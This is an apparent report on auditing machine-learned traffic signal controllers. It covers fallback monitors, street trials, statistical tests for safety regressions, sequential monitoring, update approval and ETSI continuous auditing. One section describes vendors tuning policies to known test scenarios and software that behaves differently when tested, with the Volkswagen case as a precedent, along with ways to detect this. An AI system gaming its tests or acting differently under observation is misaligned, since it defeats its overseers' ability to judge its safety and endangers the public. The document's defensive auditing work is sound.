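Before a new version controls any real lights, the city must know it can take that control away. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) recommends an established design called Simplex, in which a monitor watches the learned controller and switches control to a simpler, verified one when it detects unsafe behaviour or a broken constraint.

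The handover often depends on the least tested part of the system. In bench tests, the auditor should stop the learned controller, then make it fail less obviously, for example by having it keep sending valid commands based on readings that froze ten minutes ago. The monitor should detect both failures, preferably without relying on the same cameras as the controller. During the handover, the signals must complete their yellow and all-red intervals, and waiting pedestrians must not lose their crossing requests.

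The city then runs drills on the street, first at one intersection on a quiet night and later across the network in daytime. A single successful drill is weak evidence, because even if each switch had a 1 per cent chance of failing, all 40 intersections would switch correctly about 67 per cent of the time. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent, the city needs about 300 successful switches in a row, which eight full drills without a failure would provide.

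The fallback timings can also become outdated. A fixed plan from three years ago may not account for a new school or may send a queue across a tram line, so the city should simulate it with current traffic at least once a year. The city should also rehearse switching back to the learned controller, because traffic will have built up while the fixed plan was running.

### A few monitored intersections

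Minnesota's transport department (MnDOT) has taken max pressure through a similar sequence. Its *Toward implementation of max-pressure control on Minnesota roads* (2024) reported that the method had been simulated extensively but not tested on actual US signals, and described a bench test with a commercial controller. MnDOT planned to run it next at one signal in Hennepin County and, if that succeeded, on a corridor with three to five signals.

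In the illustrative network, the city could start with four intersections, including one with heavy pedestrian traffic and one with many cyclists. The new version would run first on weekdays in daylight. An engineer would watch live video, ready to restore the approved version with one command. The auditor's own cameras would record waits, crossings on red and near misses.

This is the first test that can show how real people respond, such as whether a longer wait persuades more of them to cross on red. It can't detect small changes in risk. If the network has 200 severe near misses a week, four average intersections have about 20. Even if the auditor knew the usual rate exactly, detecting a 10 per cent rise with the statistical power used earlier would take 32 weeks. Detecting a 50 per cent rise would take about ten days, and detecting a doubling would take three or four days.

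Close supervision can make the new version look safer than it is. Staff may take an hour to repair a camera that would otherwise stay broken for a month, and each time the engineer intervenes, they may prevent a failure that would have appeared in the results. The auditor should therefore count these interventions as results. The trial will also miss problems that arise only when all 40 junctions use the new version, because the neighbouring junctions still run the old one.

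### Alternating versions in time blocks

To compare versions across the whole network, the city can switch all 40 intersections back and forth between the approved baseline and the new version, which technology companies call a switchback experiment. Both versions stay frozen throughout, because otherwise the auditor would be studying a different policy every week. Switching intersections independently would give more comparisons, but queues formed under one version would spill into intersections controlled by the other.

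Short blocks provide more comparisons but lose more data to settling, the period when traffic still reflects the previous version. If the city discards the first half-hour of every two-hour block, it loses a quarter of its data. If it changes versions once a day at 3 a.m. and discards an hour, it loses 4 per cent of the time and hardly any traffic. The illustrative city therefore uses one-day blocks. It can check the settling time by simulating a switch and measuring how long the queues take to match those in a run without one, then allow twice that long.

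Some effects last longer than an hour. Someone who learns on Monday that the pedestrian green is slow to come may cross on red on Tuesday, when the old version is back. Such habits make the two versions look more alike than they are, so alternating between them can understate a regression. The city should keep measuring for several months after a full release.

The schedule pairs each day with the same weekday a week later, and a coin toss decides which of the two gets the new version. A fixed alternating pattern could coincide with a fortnightly market, though it would be easier to run. The auditor withholds the schedule from the vendor and anyone who classifies near misses on video.

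The unit of analysis is the block, not the vehicle, because the coin toss assigns a version to a whole day. Suppose the trial lasts two days and it rains on the day with the new version. The city then has only one day of each version to compare. The network handles 600,000 vehicle movements a day, so an analysis that treated all 1.2 million movements as independent would show a difference with near certainty, although rain may have caused all of it.

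Shared conditions reduce the information each vehicle provides. By a standard formula, m vehicles in a block with a correlation of ρ between them provide as much information as m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent vehicles. With a correlation of only 0.001, a day's 600,000 movements provide as much information as about 1,000 independent ones.

The same mistake would make the trial too short. The network has about 29 severe near misses a day. If they occurred independently, the daily count would have a standard deviation of about 5.3, and 44 pairs of days would be enough to detect a 10 per cent rise with 80 per cent power. If weather and events also change the underlying daily rate by about 15 per cent (another illustrative figure), the standard deviation is 6.9 and the trial needs 73 pairs. Rounded up to whole fortnights, the trial would take 22 weeks instead of 14.

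A 22-week trial is too long to check every weekly policy. It suits a major vendor release or the twelve-month reassessment, while the weekly versions rely on simulation, shadow runs and continued measurement. Larger harms appear sooner, and a 30 per cent rise should take about three weeks to detect.

The auditor can calculate the difference between versions for every way the coins could have landed, to see how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. With four pairs there are only 16 possibilities, so even the most extreme result has a 6 per cent probability. The trial needs at least five pairs to reach the usual 5 per cent threshold.

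The rules for stopping the trial need to be written down before the first switch. In the illustrative city, the system goes back to the approved version immediately after any breach of a crossing time, a serious injury that the new timings may have contributed to, or a day with 50 or more severe near misses, which is about three standard deviations above normal. Someone who works for neither the vendor nor the traffic department can also stop the trial. Good early results don't shorten it, and anyone who checks the comparison repeatedly needs a statistical test designed for repeated checks.

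### Trials on people who cannot opt out

A patient can refuse to join a drug trial, but a city can't ask everyone who crosses a road for consent.

Cities already change signal timings without asking the public, so traffic engineers may argue, with some justification, that a trial only adds measurement. If policy 32 raised crashes by 10 per cent, running it everywhere for 22 weeks would cause about seven additional crashes in the illustrative network. Alternation would cause three or four and provide a better comparison.

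The argument no longer holds once the city has good reason to believe that one version is more dangerous. Running that version every other day to get a more precise figure would injure people for the sake of the audit. Medical researchers use the term equipoise for real uncertainty about which treatment is better, and a street trial needs the same uncertainty about which version is safer. An auditor who has strong evidence of a serious regression should ask the city to withdraw the version and continue testing in simulation.

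The protective hardware and crossing times must stay as they are, even when there is real uncertainty. A reviewer independent of the vendor and the traffic department should approve the plan, including any random choices that the vendor adds for off-policy evaluation. The city should announce the trial, give residents a number to call, agree in advance how it will compensate anyone injured, and publish the results whatever they are. Announcing the trial may change how some people behave, but the city should not keep it secret to get cleaner data.

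A city choosing trial locations may be tempted to start where residents complain least, which could place the risk on neighbourhoods with the least political influence. Leaving out crossings near schools and care homes protects vulnerable people during the trial, but the city then won't know how the new version affects them until it runs everywhere. The city can add those crossings last, with staff at the kerb, after the version has passed at the others.

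### Vendors who tune the system to known tests

A vendor with a contract at stake has a reason to improve its test results in whatever way is easiest. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) gives two precedents for manipulated tests: a 1990s dispute over Sun Microsystems' results on the CaffeineMark software benchmark, and the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's engine software detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. Road measurements helped expose the difference.

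Engineers can tune a policy to the test without meaning to cheat, by adjusting the reward until the policy passes the known scenarios. The auditor can look for this by comparing results on the known scenarios with results on secret ones of similar difficulty. If the policy passes all 500 known scenarios but fails 7 of 100 secret ones, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

Secret scenarios become less useful over time because the vendor learns something about them from every pass or failure. The auditor should replace some each month and generate others only after the vendor has submitted a frozen version of the system. If vendors complain that they can't prepare for a test they haven't seen, the city can publish the safety limits, the types of scenario and plenty of examples, and keep only the specific cases secret.

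The auditor can check for software that behaves differently under test by mixing recorded street inputs with the artificial ones used on the bench. If the policy's choices on the recorded inputs differ from the choices logged on the street, either the bench copy is a different version or some part of the software responds to being tested.

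## Deciding whether safety has got worse

A policy that is exactly as safe as the approved baseline will still have more near misses in some weeks than in others. An auditor working from limited data can therefore miss a real regression, which leaves a more dangerous system in service, or raise a false alarm about a safe one. Withdrawing a safe system takes staff time and lengthens queues, and after several false alarms the operator may stop responding to alarms at all. With the same data, moving the alarm threshold to make one error rarer makes the other more common.

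### Three possible verdicts

The auditor needs to be able to conclude that the system is no worse than the tolerance allows, that it is worse, or that there isn't yet enough evidence to tell. Suppose the approved baseline had 200 severe near misses a week and the city tolerates 10 per cent more. The auditor divides the new version's count by the expected count, calculates the range of true ratios that fit the data (the confidence interval), and compares that range with 1.10. The figures in the table are illustrative.

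| Severe near misses | Ratio to baseline | Confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 205 in one week | 1.025 | 0.91 to 1.14 | Undecided |
| 820 in four weeks | 1.025 | 0.97 to 1.08 | No worse than the tolerance |
| 960 in four weeks | 1.20 | 1.14 to 1.26 | Worse |

The ratio is the same in the top two rows, but one week of data is still consistent with a rise of 14 per cent. The intervals allow a 5 per cent chance of error at each end. They are calculated as if the baseline rate were known exactly and the near misses were independent, so realistic intervals would be wider.

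Vendors may prefer a simpler rule, under which an update passes unless a test finds a significant deterioration. Under this rule, a harmful update is more likely to pass when the data are poor. The illustrative network has about three crashes a week, so a test on one week's data that keeps false alarms below 5 per cent can detect a deterioration only if there are at least seven crashes. If a new policy raised crashes by half, that would happen in only about 18 per cent of weeks. In the other 82 per cent, the vendor could report no significant change.

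Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) calculate how much the choice of release rule matters in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*. In their example, an update lowers a performance score by 0.20 when the tolerance is 0.05, and the estimate of the change has a standard error of 0.10. This update would be released 56 per cent of the time under a rule that allows any update without detected harm, but less than 0.1 per cent of the time under a rule that requires evidence that any loss is within the tolerance.

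They also simulated an update that was slightly beyond the tolerance for one of 32 groups. The lenient rule, which releases an update if no harm is detected, released it in 99.7 per cent of trials, while the stricter rule released it in 2.6 per cent. The lenient rule did worse with many groups because testing 32 groups for harm requires a higher threshold for each one to avoid false alarms.

The stricter rule needs no such correction when an update must pass for every group. An update that is too dangerous for cyclists has at most a 5 per cent chance of passing the cyclists' test, and so of being released, however many other groups there are. But safe updates fail more often as the number of groups grows. If a safe version has an 80 per cent chance of passing for each of six groups, and the results are independent, it passes all six only 26 per cent of the time.

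The procedure that Zhang and colleagues propose keeps the old version when the evidence is inconclusive. In their experiments on a public set of handwritten digits, it kept the old version every time because there was too little data to approve any update. A city that adopts this stricter rule without collecting enough data will get the same result.

### Rules that must never be broken

For a first-tier rule, such as the minimum crossing time, one confirmed violation is enough to conclude that safety has got worse. A record with no violations is harder to interpret. As with the filmed intersections, an auditor who sees no violations in n independent cycles can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 3/n, because at that rate the chance of seeing none would be about 5 per cent. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends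 the same formula to surgeons who have not yet had a particular complication, provided n is above 30.

On the illustrative network, which runs 268,800 cycles a week, a week without violations bounds the rate at about one in 90,000 cycles. The rate could still be as high as three violations a week, or about 156 a year. To show with the same confidence that violations occur less than once a year, the network would need three years without one, and the policy would have changed about 156 times by then. For these rules, evidence that the protective hardware works is much more useful than a week without violations.

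The formula also assumes independent trials with a constant probability, as O'Reilly's *Case Summary* points out. Signal cycles are seldom independent. Suppose the fault is a software process that hangs for half an hour and spoils all 20 cycles in that time. The auditor has then observed 13,440 independent trials rather than 268,800, and the bound weakens from one in 90,000 to one in 4,480. If the fault comes from a wrong setting that affects every cycle at an intersection, the auditor has observed only 40 intersections. If it depends on weather across the whole city, the auditor has observed only seven days, and seven days without a fault are compatible with a fault on as many as 35 per cent of days.

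Rare situations need their own bounds. If ambulances requested priority ten times that week and got it every time, the failure rate could still be as high as 26 per cent. (The 3/n formula gives 30 per cent, which is slightly too high because n is so small.)

Averaging the bounds or using them to rank versions is also a mistake. Each intersection completes 6,720 cycles a week, which gives a bound of one in 2,240. The average of 40 such bounds is still one in 2,240, although the pooled data support one in 90,000. A version that ran for a day would get a bound seven times higher than one that ran for a week, even though neither had failed. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism and that comparing them can give incoherent results.

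### Repeated looks at the same data

An ordinary statistical test assumes a single look at the results, at a time fixed in advance. An auditor who recalculates every morning and stops at the first significant result has another chance of a false result every day. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, simulated updates whose rate of unwanted changes was exactly at a 2 per cent limit. When they recalculated a standard 95 per cent bound after every five observations, it wrongly cleared 33 per cent of these updates instead of the intended 5 per cent. Two methods designed for repeated looks wrongly cleared 0.05 and 3.3 per cent.

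Those methods are anytime-valid tests, whose error-rate guarantee holds however often someone inspects the results. In *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference*, Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues (2022) describe the evidence in these tests as a player's wealth in a betting game. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, uses the same analogy, in which the game is fair if the claim being tested is true, so large winnings are evidence against the claim.

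On the illustrative network, the bettor starts with €1 and bets against the claim that the new version averages at most 220 severe near misses a week. We assume that weekly counts follow a normal distribution around their average with a standard deviation of 20, which includes some effect from the weather. After a week with x near misses, the bettor's money is multiplied by

factor = e^((x − 220)/20 − 1/2)

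This factor is the probability of x if the true average were 240, divided by its probability if the true average were 220. A count above 230 increases the money, and a lower count reduces it. The factor averages exactly 1 if the true average is 220, and less than 1 if the true average is lower.

The auditor raises an alarm when the money reaches €20. In a fair game, no plan for stopping lets a bettor finish with more, on average, than they started with. If the chance of ever reaching €20 were above 5 per cent, a bettor who stopped there would finish with more than 0.05 × €20, or €1, on average, which is impossible because they started with €1. The chance of a false alarm is therefore at most 5 per cent over the whole test, even with daily checks.

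### Cumulative-sum charts

The bet is slower to detect a deterioration if the system has worked well for a long time beforehand. At 200 near misses a week, the bettor's money shrinks by a factor of about 4.5 every week. After 20 such weeks, a rise to 250 would take about 33 weeks to trigger the alarm, because the bettor would first have to win back the losses. A running average has a similar weakness. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026), for example, tests the average risk since monitoring began, so 39 good weeks would dilute the effect of a bad 40th week.

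Cumulative-sum charts, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954, avoid this by ignoring past good results. The auditor calculates

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + (x − 220)/20 − k)

and raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold h. According to *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, k is usually half the shift that the user wants to detect quickly, in standard deviations. For a shift of one standard deviation, here 20 near misses, k is 1/2. The amount added each week is then the logarithm of the betting factor, so the chart amounts to a bet in which the bettor gets a new €1 whenever the money falls below €1.

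The table applies both methods to the same illustrative counts. The average rises to about 250 from week 3.

| Week | Severe near misses | Betting factor | Money (alarm at €20) | Cumulative sum (alarm above 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 212 | 0.41 | €0.41 | 0 |
| 2 | 204 | 0.27 | €0.11 | 0 |
| 3 | 246 | 2.23 | €0.25 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 258 | 4.06 | €1.00 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 244 | 2.01 | €2.01 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 274 | 9.03 | €18.17 | 5.1, alarm |
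| 7 | 250 | 2.72 | €49.40, alarm | 6.1 |

The chart raises the alarm a week earlier because the two good weeks at the start don't offset the later rise. Any chart will raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, and its threshold controls the average time between false alarms. With k at 1/2 and h at 5, that average is 465 observations for a chart that detects both rises and falls. If the true average is exactly 220, a chart that detects only rises has about half as many false alarms, or one every 18 years on average with weekly data.

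The anytime-valid test suits a single frozen version monitored from the day it starts, while the cumulative-sum chart is better for a network that is retrained every week and could deteriorate at any time. An auditor who wants the contract to cite an established procedure can use ISO's *Control charts* (2021), which covers cumulative-sum charts for both measurements and counts.

Both calculations depend on the assumed standard deviation. If weekly counts really varied by 30 instead of 20, the betting factor would average 1.87 at the tolerance instead of 1, so the game would no longer be fair and the chance of a false alarm would rise well above 5 per cent. The auditor should therefore estimate the variation from at least a year of past data. *E-detectors* (2022) describes a way to detect changes that doesn't assume a particular distribution and has guarantees for finite amounts of data. *Sequential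 change-point detection* (2022) shows that the classic cumulative-sum chart fits the same framework, which gives a lower limit on the average time between false alarms without a simulation. For a threshold of 5, this limit is e⁵, or about 148 weeks, though the true average is longer.

The bettor can also bet that the new version is better than the tolerance. If the average is still 200, the money takes about six typical weeks to reach €20. The city will therefore almost never be able to use near misses on the street to clear a weekly policy before the next one replaces it. It can use them to clear a version it has frozen, or to show that the whole sequence of policies has stayed within the tolerance.

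### Weather, roadworks and failing detectors

An alarm shows that near misses have increased, but not that the policy caused the increase. The auditor can compare the network with similar intersections that don't use the learning system, and compare the current policy with the frozen baseline under the same conditions.

Suppose the baseline period lasted eight weeks, with 1,600 severe near misses on the network and 800 at a set of comparison intersections. In four dark, wet weeks in November, the network has 944, which is 18 per cent above the baseline rate. Judged on the network's count alone, the interval for the ratio to baseline is 1.12 to 1.24 and the verdict is "worse". But the comparison sites have 460, which is 15 per cent above their own baseline rate. Relative to them, the network's ratio is 1.18/1.15, or 1.03. The interval widens to 0.91 to 1.15 because all four counts now contribute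 uncertainty, and the verdict changes to "undecided". Most of the apparent regression also occurred at the comparison sites, but four weeks of data are too few to rule out a real one.

Comparison sites don't always separate the causes. If a new policy pushes traffic onto the comparison streets, which have ordinary signals, near misses will rise there too and hide the regression. Running the frozen baseline again for some days, in the alternating blocks described earlier, avoids this problem because it compares the two versions on the same streets. The table gives the usual pattern for each cause.

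| Cause | Comparison sites | Frozen baseline, run again | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| New policy | Little change | Near misses fall back | Replay shows changed decisions |
| Weather or season | Similar rise | Similar rise | The same months of earlier years |
| Roadworks | A rise only near the works | Similar rise | Permits and closure records |
| Failing detector | Little change | Often a similar rise | The auditor's own cameras disagree with the logs |

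A failing detector can cause either an apparent or a real rise in near misses. If the detector is also used to count near misses, the rise may exist only in the records, so the auditor should measure safety with their own cameras. If the detector feeds the policy, the rise may be real, and the frozen baseline will often perform worse too because it receives the same bad inputs. If the baseline still works safely with a failed detector and the new policy doesn't, the policy has become less robust, and the auditor should report a safety regression as well as the broken detector.

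If the baseline version has also become more dangerous, conditions in the city no longer match those covered by the original certificate. The streets are less safe, but going back to the old version would not help.

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a warning system should detect harmful shifts in conditions and ignore benign ones. For a signal network, this means testing whether near misses and waiting times have got worse, rather than whether traffic has changed. For example, a festival can double the number of pedestrians without making a crossing more dangerous for each of them.

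### Labelling only the disagreements

Pedestrian detectors can be compared much faster, because the old and new camera software can process the same images. Labelling takes the most work, since a person has to look at each image and record whether someone was really waiting. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026), a September preprint by a single independent researcher, proposes a method called DISCERN to reduce this work.

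The method starts from the fact that two versions can differ in error only where their outputs differ. If both report an empty kerb, they are both right or both wrong, and the image contributes nothing to the difference between them. Let Δ be the new version's average error minus the old version's, ρ the share of images on which they disagree, and B the largest possible difference in error on one image. Agreements contribute zero and each disagreement at most B, so

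|Δ| ≤ Bρ

For a yes-or-no detector that scores 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, B is 1. If an update changes the answer on 0.6 per cent of images, the error rates before and after the update can't differ by more than 0.6 percentage points. With a tolerance of 1 point, the auditor can clear the update without labelling any images, provided there are enough of them to show that the disagreement rate is below 1 per cent.

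If the versions disagree more often, someone has to label the images on which they differ. Suppose they differ on 300 of 10,000 images, and labelling shows that the new version is right on 120 and the old one on 180. The new version then makes 60 more errors, a difference of 0.6 percentage points. Labelling all 10,000 images would have given the same figure. A one-off calculation puts the upper limit on the difference at about 0.9 points, so the update is slightly worse but within the tolerance. A "regression" verdict from DISCERN would also be true here, because it means only that the new version is worse by some amount. Before acting on an alarm, the city should therefore check whether it means that the new version is worse by any amount or by more than the tolerance.

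DISCERN labels a random sample of the disagreements and weights each label to make up for those it skips. It uses an anytime-valid method, so the auditor can stop as soon as the evidence is sufficient. The guarantee holds only if the decision to label an image does not depend on the true answer, so it no longer holds if staff label only the disagreements that led to complaints.

Balachandran tested the method mainly on classifiers for text, documents and images. At a tolerance of 1 point, 56 per cent of 1,672 audits of benign updates needed no labels. The 163 benign audits with too much disagreement for the label-free check needed a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when labelling images at random. The method detected 651 of 660 deliberately introduced regressions of at least 2 points and raised no false alarms in 2,406 opportunities.

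These results depend on the kinds of update in the test. Many of the benign updates, such as compressed or retrained copies, changed almost no outputs, but a new generation of camera software may change far more. The guarantee also assumes that the stream of data doesn't change over time. When Balachandran introduced sudden shifts, the method's interval missed the true value in 15.9 per cent of runs instead of at most 5. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 observations reduced the misses to 6.5 per cent.

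### DISCERN and the pedestrian detector

A city that copied the 1-point tolerance for its cameras could overlook a serious regression. If someone is waiting in only 5 per cent of images, a disagreement rate of 0.6 per cent could mean that the new version misses people in 12 per cent of those images, even though the overall error rate would still be within the tolerance. The auditor can use a separate heat-sensitive camera to identify when someone is at the kerb, then apply the bound to those images alone. It should repeat this for wheelchair users, children and people crossing in the dark. The method can't detect people whom both versions miss, so it can show that a detector hasn't got worse but not that it is good enough.

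Label-free clearance can't work for an update that is supposed to change many answers. Usama and Qadir describe a language-model update that targeted 8.9 per cent of inputs and changed 23.7 per cent of the decisions there. Those changes alone made the old and new models disagree on 2.1 per cent of all inputs, so the update could never pass a 2 per cent limit on disagreement. They propose that the developer declare in advance where the update may change decisions, and that the auditor test how often it changes them elsewhere.

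For a camera update meant to improve detection at night, the auditor would count how many daylight images get a different answer after the update. If 451 daylight images showed no change, the simpler of the paper's two tests would show that the rate of change is below 2 per cent. The images must be close to independent, so successive frames from one camera don't qualify. The test uses no labels, so it also counts improvements as changes. In the paper's experiments, often only 7 to 36 per cent of the decisions changed by an update for a particular subject or policy fell inside the declared area. The experiments used language models, but the finding is a good reason to test a vendor's claim that an update affects only night images.

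### Why the bound fails for a signal controller

The detector's bound doesn't transfer directly to a controller, because a controller's choices change the traffic it handles next. Replays can mislead for the same reason. A camera update doesn't change the next image, but a new timing policy might hold one green a little longer, and ten minutes later the queue could block the next junction. By then both policies might choose the same phase, so the shadow run would record agreement while the harm occurs.

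Suppose the policies disagree in one cycle out of 1,000, and each disagreement affects traffic for 30 cycles. Up to 3 per cent of cycles could then be more dangerous, 30 times as many as the disagreement rate suggests. Multiplying the bound by 30 would still not make it safe to use, because the new policy would face queues that the old one never created, and nobody has measured how often the two would disagree when faced with them. Labelling doesn't work either, because a person can see from an image who was waiting but can't tell whether serving a skipped pedestrian green would have prevented a crash.

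The bound is still useful when it is zero, because if a new policy makes the same choice as the old one in every cycle, the traffic and the risk stay the same. When the policies disagree, the auditor can use the disagreements to decide which cases to simulate and which video to watch, but needs simulation or a street trial to measure their effect.

### Fifty-two updates a year

If a safe network is tested every week and each test has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the expected number of false alarms is 2.6 a year. The chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95⁵², or about 93 per cent, if the tests are independent. Tests that use the same baseline data are not fully independent, which changes that probability but not the expected number.

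The same calculation applies to dangerous versions that pass by luck. A vendor who trains 20 unsafe candidates and tests each at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance that at least one passes, if the results are independent. In a simulation by Zhang and colleagues, a harmful candidate was released in 97.5 per cent of trials when 100 were searched, and correcting for the number of candidates reduced this to 3.0 per cent. The vendor should choose a candidate on one set of data, and the auditor should test it on another.

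Small deteriorations can also accumulate without any statistical error. If every update is 1 per cent worse than the one before, each passes under a tolerance of 10 per cent. After 52 updates, the system is 68 per cent more dangerous than at the start (1.01⁵² ≈ 1.68).

Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, studied both problems years before DISCERN. They treated the approval of updates as a long series of linked tests. They also borrowed the term "bio-creep" from drug research, where the standard can gradually fall if each new drug is slightly worse than the last but still within the tolerance.

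One study simulated several approval rules for a diagnostic program, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. The table gives the average sensitivity (the share of true cases detected) of the version in use at the end of the simulation.

| Approval rule | Updates that slowly get worse | Updates that improve, then fluctuate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the first version | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Compare with the latest approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
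| Compare with the first version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Compare with every approved version, with a shared error budget | 0.78 | 0.80 |

Comparing only with the latest version allowed the slow decline. Comparing only with the first version prevented it, but when the first version was weak, this rule allowed later improvements to be lost. Comparing with every approved version worked well in both cases.

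An update can pass a test for improvement and still exceed an error limit. In *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026), software analysts kept proposing new decision rules. Testing these rules only for improvement let through some that were above the 5 per cent error limit in all 20 runs. Continual validation against the limit kept every deployed rule within it.

### A shared error budget and a fixed baseline

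The remedy for repeated testing is to divide the total allowed chance of error among all the tests. The chance of at least one error is never more than the sum of the chances of each error, whether or not the errors are independent. For a total of 5 per cent over 52 tests, each test is allowed a 5/52 per cent chance of error, or about 0.1 per cent.

If the number of updates is unknown, Usama and Qadir use a series of shrinking shares. With a total budget α, update number k gets

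α_k = 6α / (π²k²)

The shares never add up to more than α, however many updates follow, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6. If α is 5 per cent, the first update gets about 3 per cent, the tenth about 0.03 per cent and the fifty-second about 0.001 per cent. An equal split suits a city that knows it will run 52 tests before the next full assessment.

Stricter tests need more evidence. With an equal split, the bettor has to reach €1,040 instead of €20, which takes about seven weeks instead of three if near misses average 250 a week. The city should therefore apply the shared budget to the error it most wants to avoid, clearing a version that is worse than the tolerance. It can accept a false alarm, which leads to an investigation, every year or two in return for faster detection.

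Feng and colleagues make the budget less restrictive in two ways. Their rules limit errors within a moving window of time, so a test stops counting against the budget once it falls outside the window. One rule also increases the budget, but only after an update has proved better than the previous benchmark, so a vendor can't gain more by alternating between two equally good versions.

Comparing each version with the fixed baseline described earlier stops small losses adding up. If every accepted version is truly within 10 per cent of the baseline, the total loss can't exceed 10 per cent, however many updates there have been. The cumulative-sum chart also uses a fixed reference, of 220 near misses. If the rate rose by exactly 1 per cent a week from 200, without chance variation, the chart would raise an alarm in week 23, when the rate was about 26 per cent higher than at the start. A test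 with the same tolerance that compared each week's version with the previous week's would never raise one. The auditor should also compare each new version with the best approved one, to protect improvements made since the baseline.

These guarantees weaken when conditions change. In simulations where different versions were better at different times, the rule that compared each update with every approved version ended with a sensitivity of 0.63, against 0.77 for keeping the first version. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) confirms that the earlier method controls errors only if the data keep the same distribution. A traffic policy approved on summer data could be worse than the baseline in winter, so the auditor should repeat the comparison in each season.

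Feng and colleagues also studied only software that informs doctors, excluding software that prescribes treatment and so affects patients' outcomes. A pedestrian detector resembles the software they studied, but a signal controller is closer to the kind they excluded. The error budget and fixed baseline still apply to the controller, but the data for each comparison have to come from simulation or the street. Even for software that only informs, they found that their two rules with error budgets could not control errors indefinitely without a large loss of average performance. They suggest a comprehensive expert review every couple of years, with automatic approval in between. The twelve-month limit in the sample envelope provides such a review, after which the city can approve a new baseline and start a new error budget.

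## Running the audit over time and acting on a finding

Tests and error budgets protect the public only if somebody runs the tests on schedule and has the authority to act on the results. The standards body ETSI has published a procedure for running the tests, *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026), which replaces the one-off audit with continuous auditing for as long as the system is in service. ETSI (2026) presents it as support for the post-market monitoring that the EU AI Act requires, although the Act doesn't prescribe this method.

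### The ETSI procedure in working order

The vendor starts with scoping, listing every rule that applies to the system. Where rules conflict, law takes precedence over harmonised standards, which take precedence over industry practice and the vendor's own policies.

The vendor then translates the rules into measurements. It assigns each rule to a quality dimension, such as robustness, and lists the risks. It turns each risk into a requirement with a metric and a way to measure it. In the illustrative network, the risk might be that the policy keeps postponing the pedestrian green. The requirement would be that every registered request gets a green within 90 seconds, and the metric would be the number of requests that don't, with a threshold of zero. The software calculates each wait from the controller's event log. The vendor must also set how often it measures, justify the threshold and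 describe the uncertainty in the measurements, including any from AI in the measuring tool.

All of this goes into one machine-readable file that configures the assessment software. The people with an interest in the system approve the file at the start and again after any significant change to the system, its data or the rules. If another company supplies the cameras, the file can include a query to that company's own assessment.

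From then on, the software collects logs, policy parameters, settings and test results automatically. Each new version, scheduled date or warning sign, such as a marked change in the input data, triggers a round of assessment. The software compares each result with its threshold and reports the system as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. If a result misses its threshold, the system loses its conformity status or gets a lower one. The next round checks whether the correction worked, so no separate follow-up visit is needed.

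ETSI illustrates a failed assessment with an invented sales forecaster for an online shop. The assessment uses the Population Stability Index, which measures how far the mix of inputs has moved since training. The analyst multiplies the change in each category's share by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, then adds up the results. Suppose half of a network's pedestrian requests used to come in the morning, 30 per cent in the afternoon and 20 per cent in the evening, and the shares are now 30, 30 and 40 per cent. The index is −0.2 × ln 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 × ln 2, or about 0.24. ETSI's forecaster scored 0.27 against a limit of 0.20, so its status became "non-conformant (temporary)" and its maker had eight days to retrain it on recent data.

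A city should not copy this example for its signals, because the index measures changes in traffic rather than in safety. It stays at zero when traffic is unchanged, even if a bad policy replaces a good one. Retraining on recent data might also repeat the step that caused the problem.

### Roles and paths

ETSI defines three roles. The auditee, usually the vendor, is responsible for the system. The auditing party judges the evidence, and the attesting body announces the result. Who fills the last two roles depends on the assessment path.

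| Path | Auditing party | Attesting body |
|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The vendor | The vendor |
| Third-party assessment | An outside auditor | Usually the same auditor |
| Certification | An accredited certification body | The same body, which issues or revokes a certificate |

A certification body can start from a report made on either of the other paths, including a self-assessment. ETSI also describes a "living certificate", which the body's computers can renew or revoke automatically as they continuously read the vendor's evidence. The vendor is liable for the integrity of the evidence, and the certification body for applying the rules correctly. In *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment*, an account of the method by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, outside auditors assess the evidence and a governing authority decides on the certificate.

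### What the outside auditor has to repeat

The weak point of every path is that the auditee does much of the work. It sets the scope, chooses the metrics, maintains the measuring equipment and supervises the measurements. An outside auditor assesses the evidence the auditee provides and, "where applicable", verifies or formally accepts the scope and metrics.

ETSI's rules also remove a risk from the assessment once the vendor accepts it. A vendor that accepted the risk of its cameras missing people in dark clothing could stay compliant for years without measuring that risk. In another of ETSI's examples, a support assistant may leak personal data in up to 0.5 per cent of its outputs and log entries because its own engineers documented that rate as acceptable.

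It makes sense to give the vendor this work because it knows the system best, and an outsider could hardly install measuring software in every component. ETSI also requires the vendor to justify its thresholds and keep a traceable record from each rule to each result. But if the vendor measures the wrong thing, even a complete record won't reveal the danger. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes letting auditors of the most advanced AI models define the metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating those the company has chosen.

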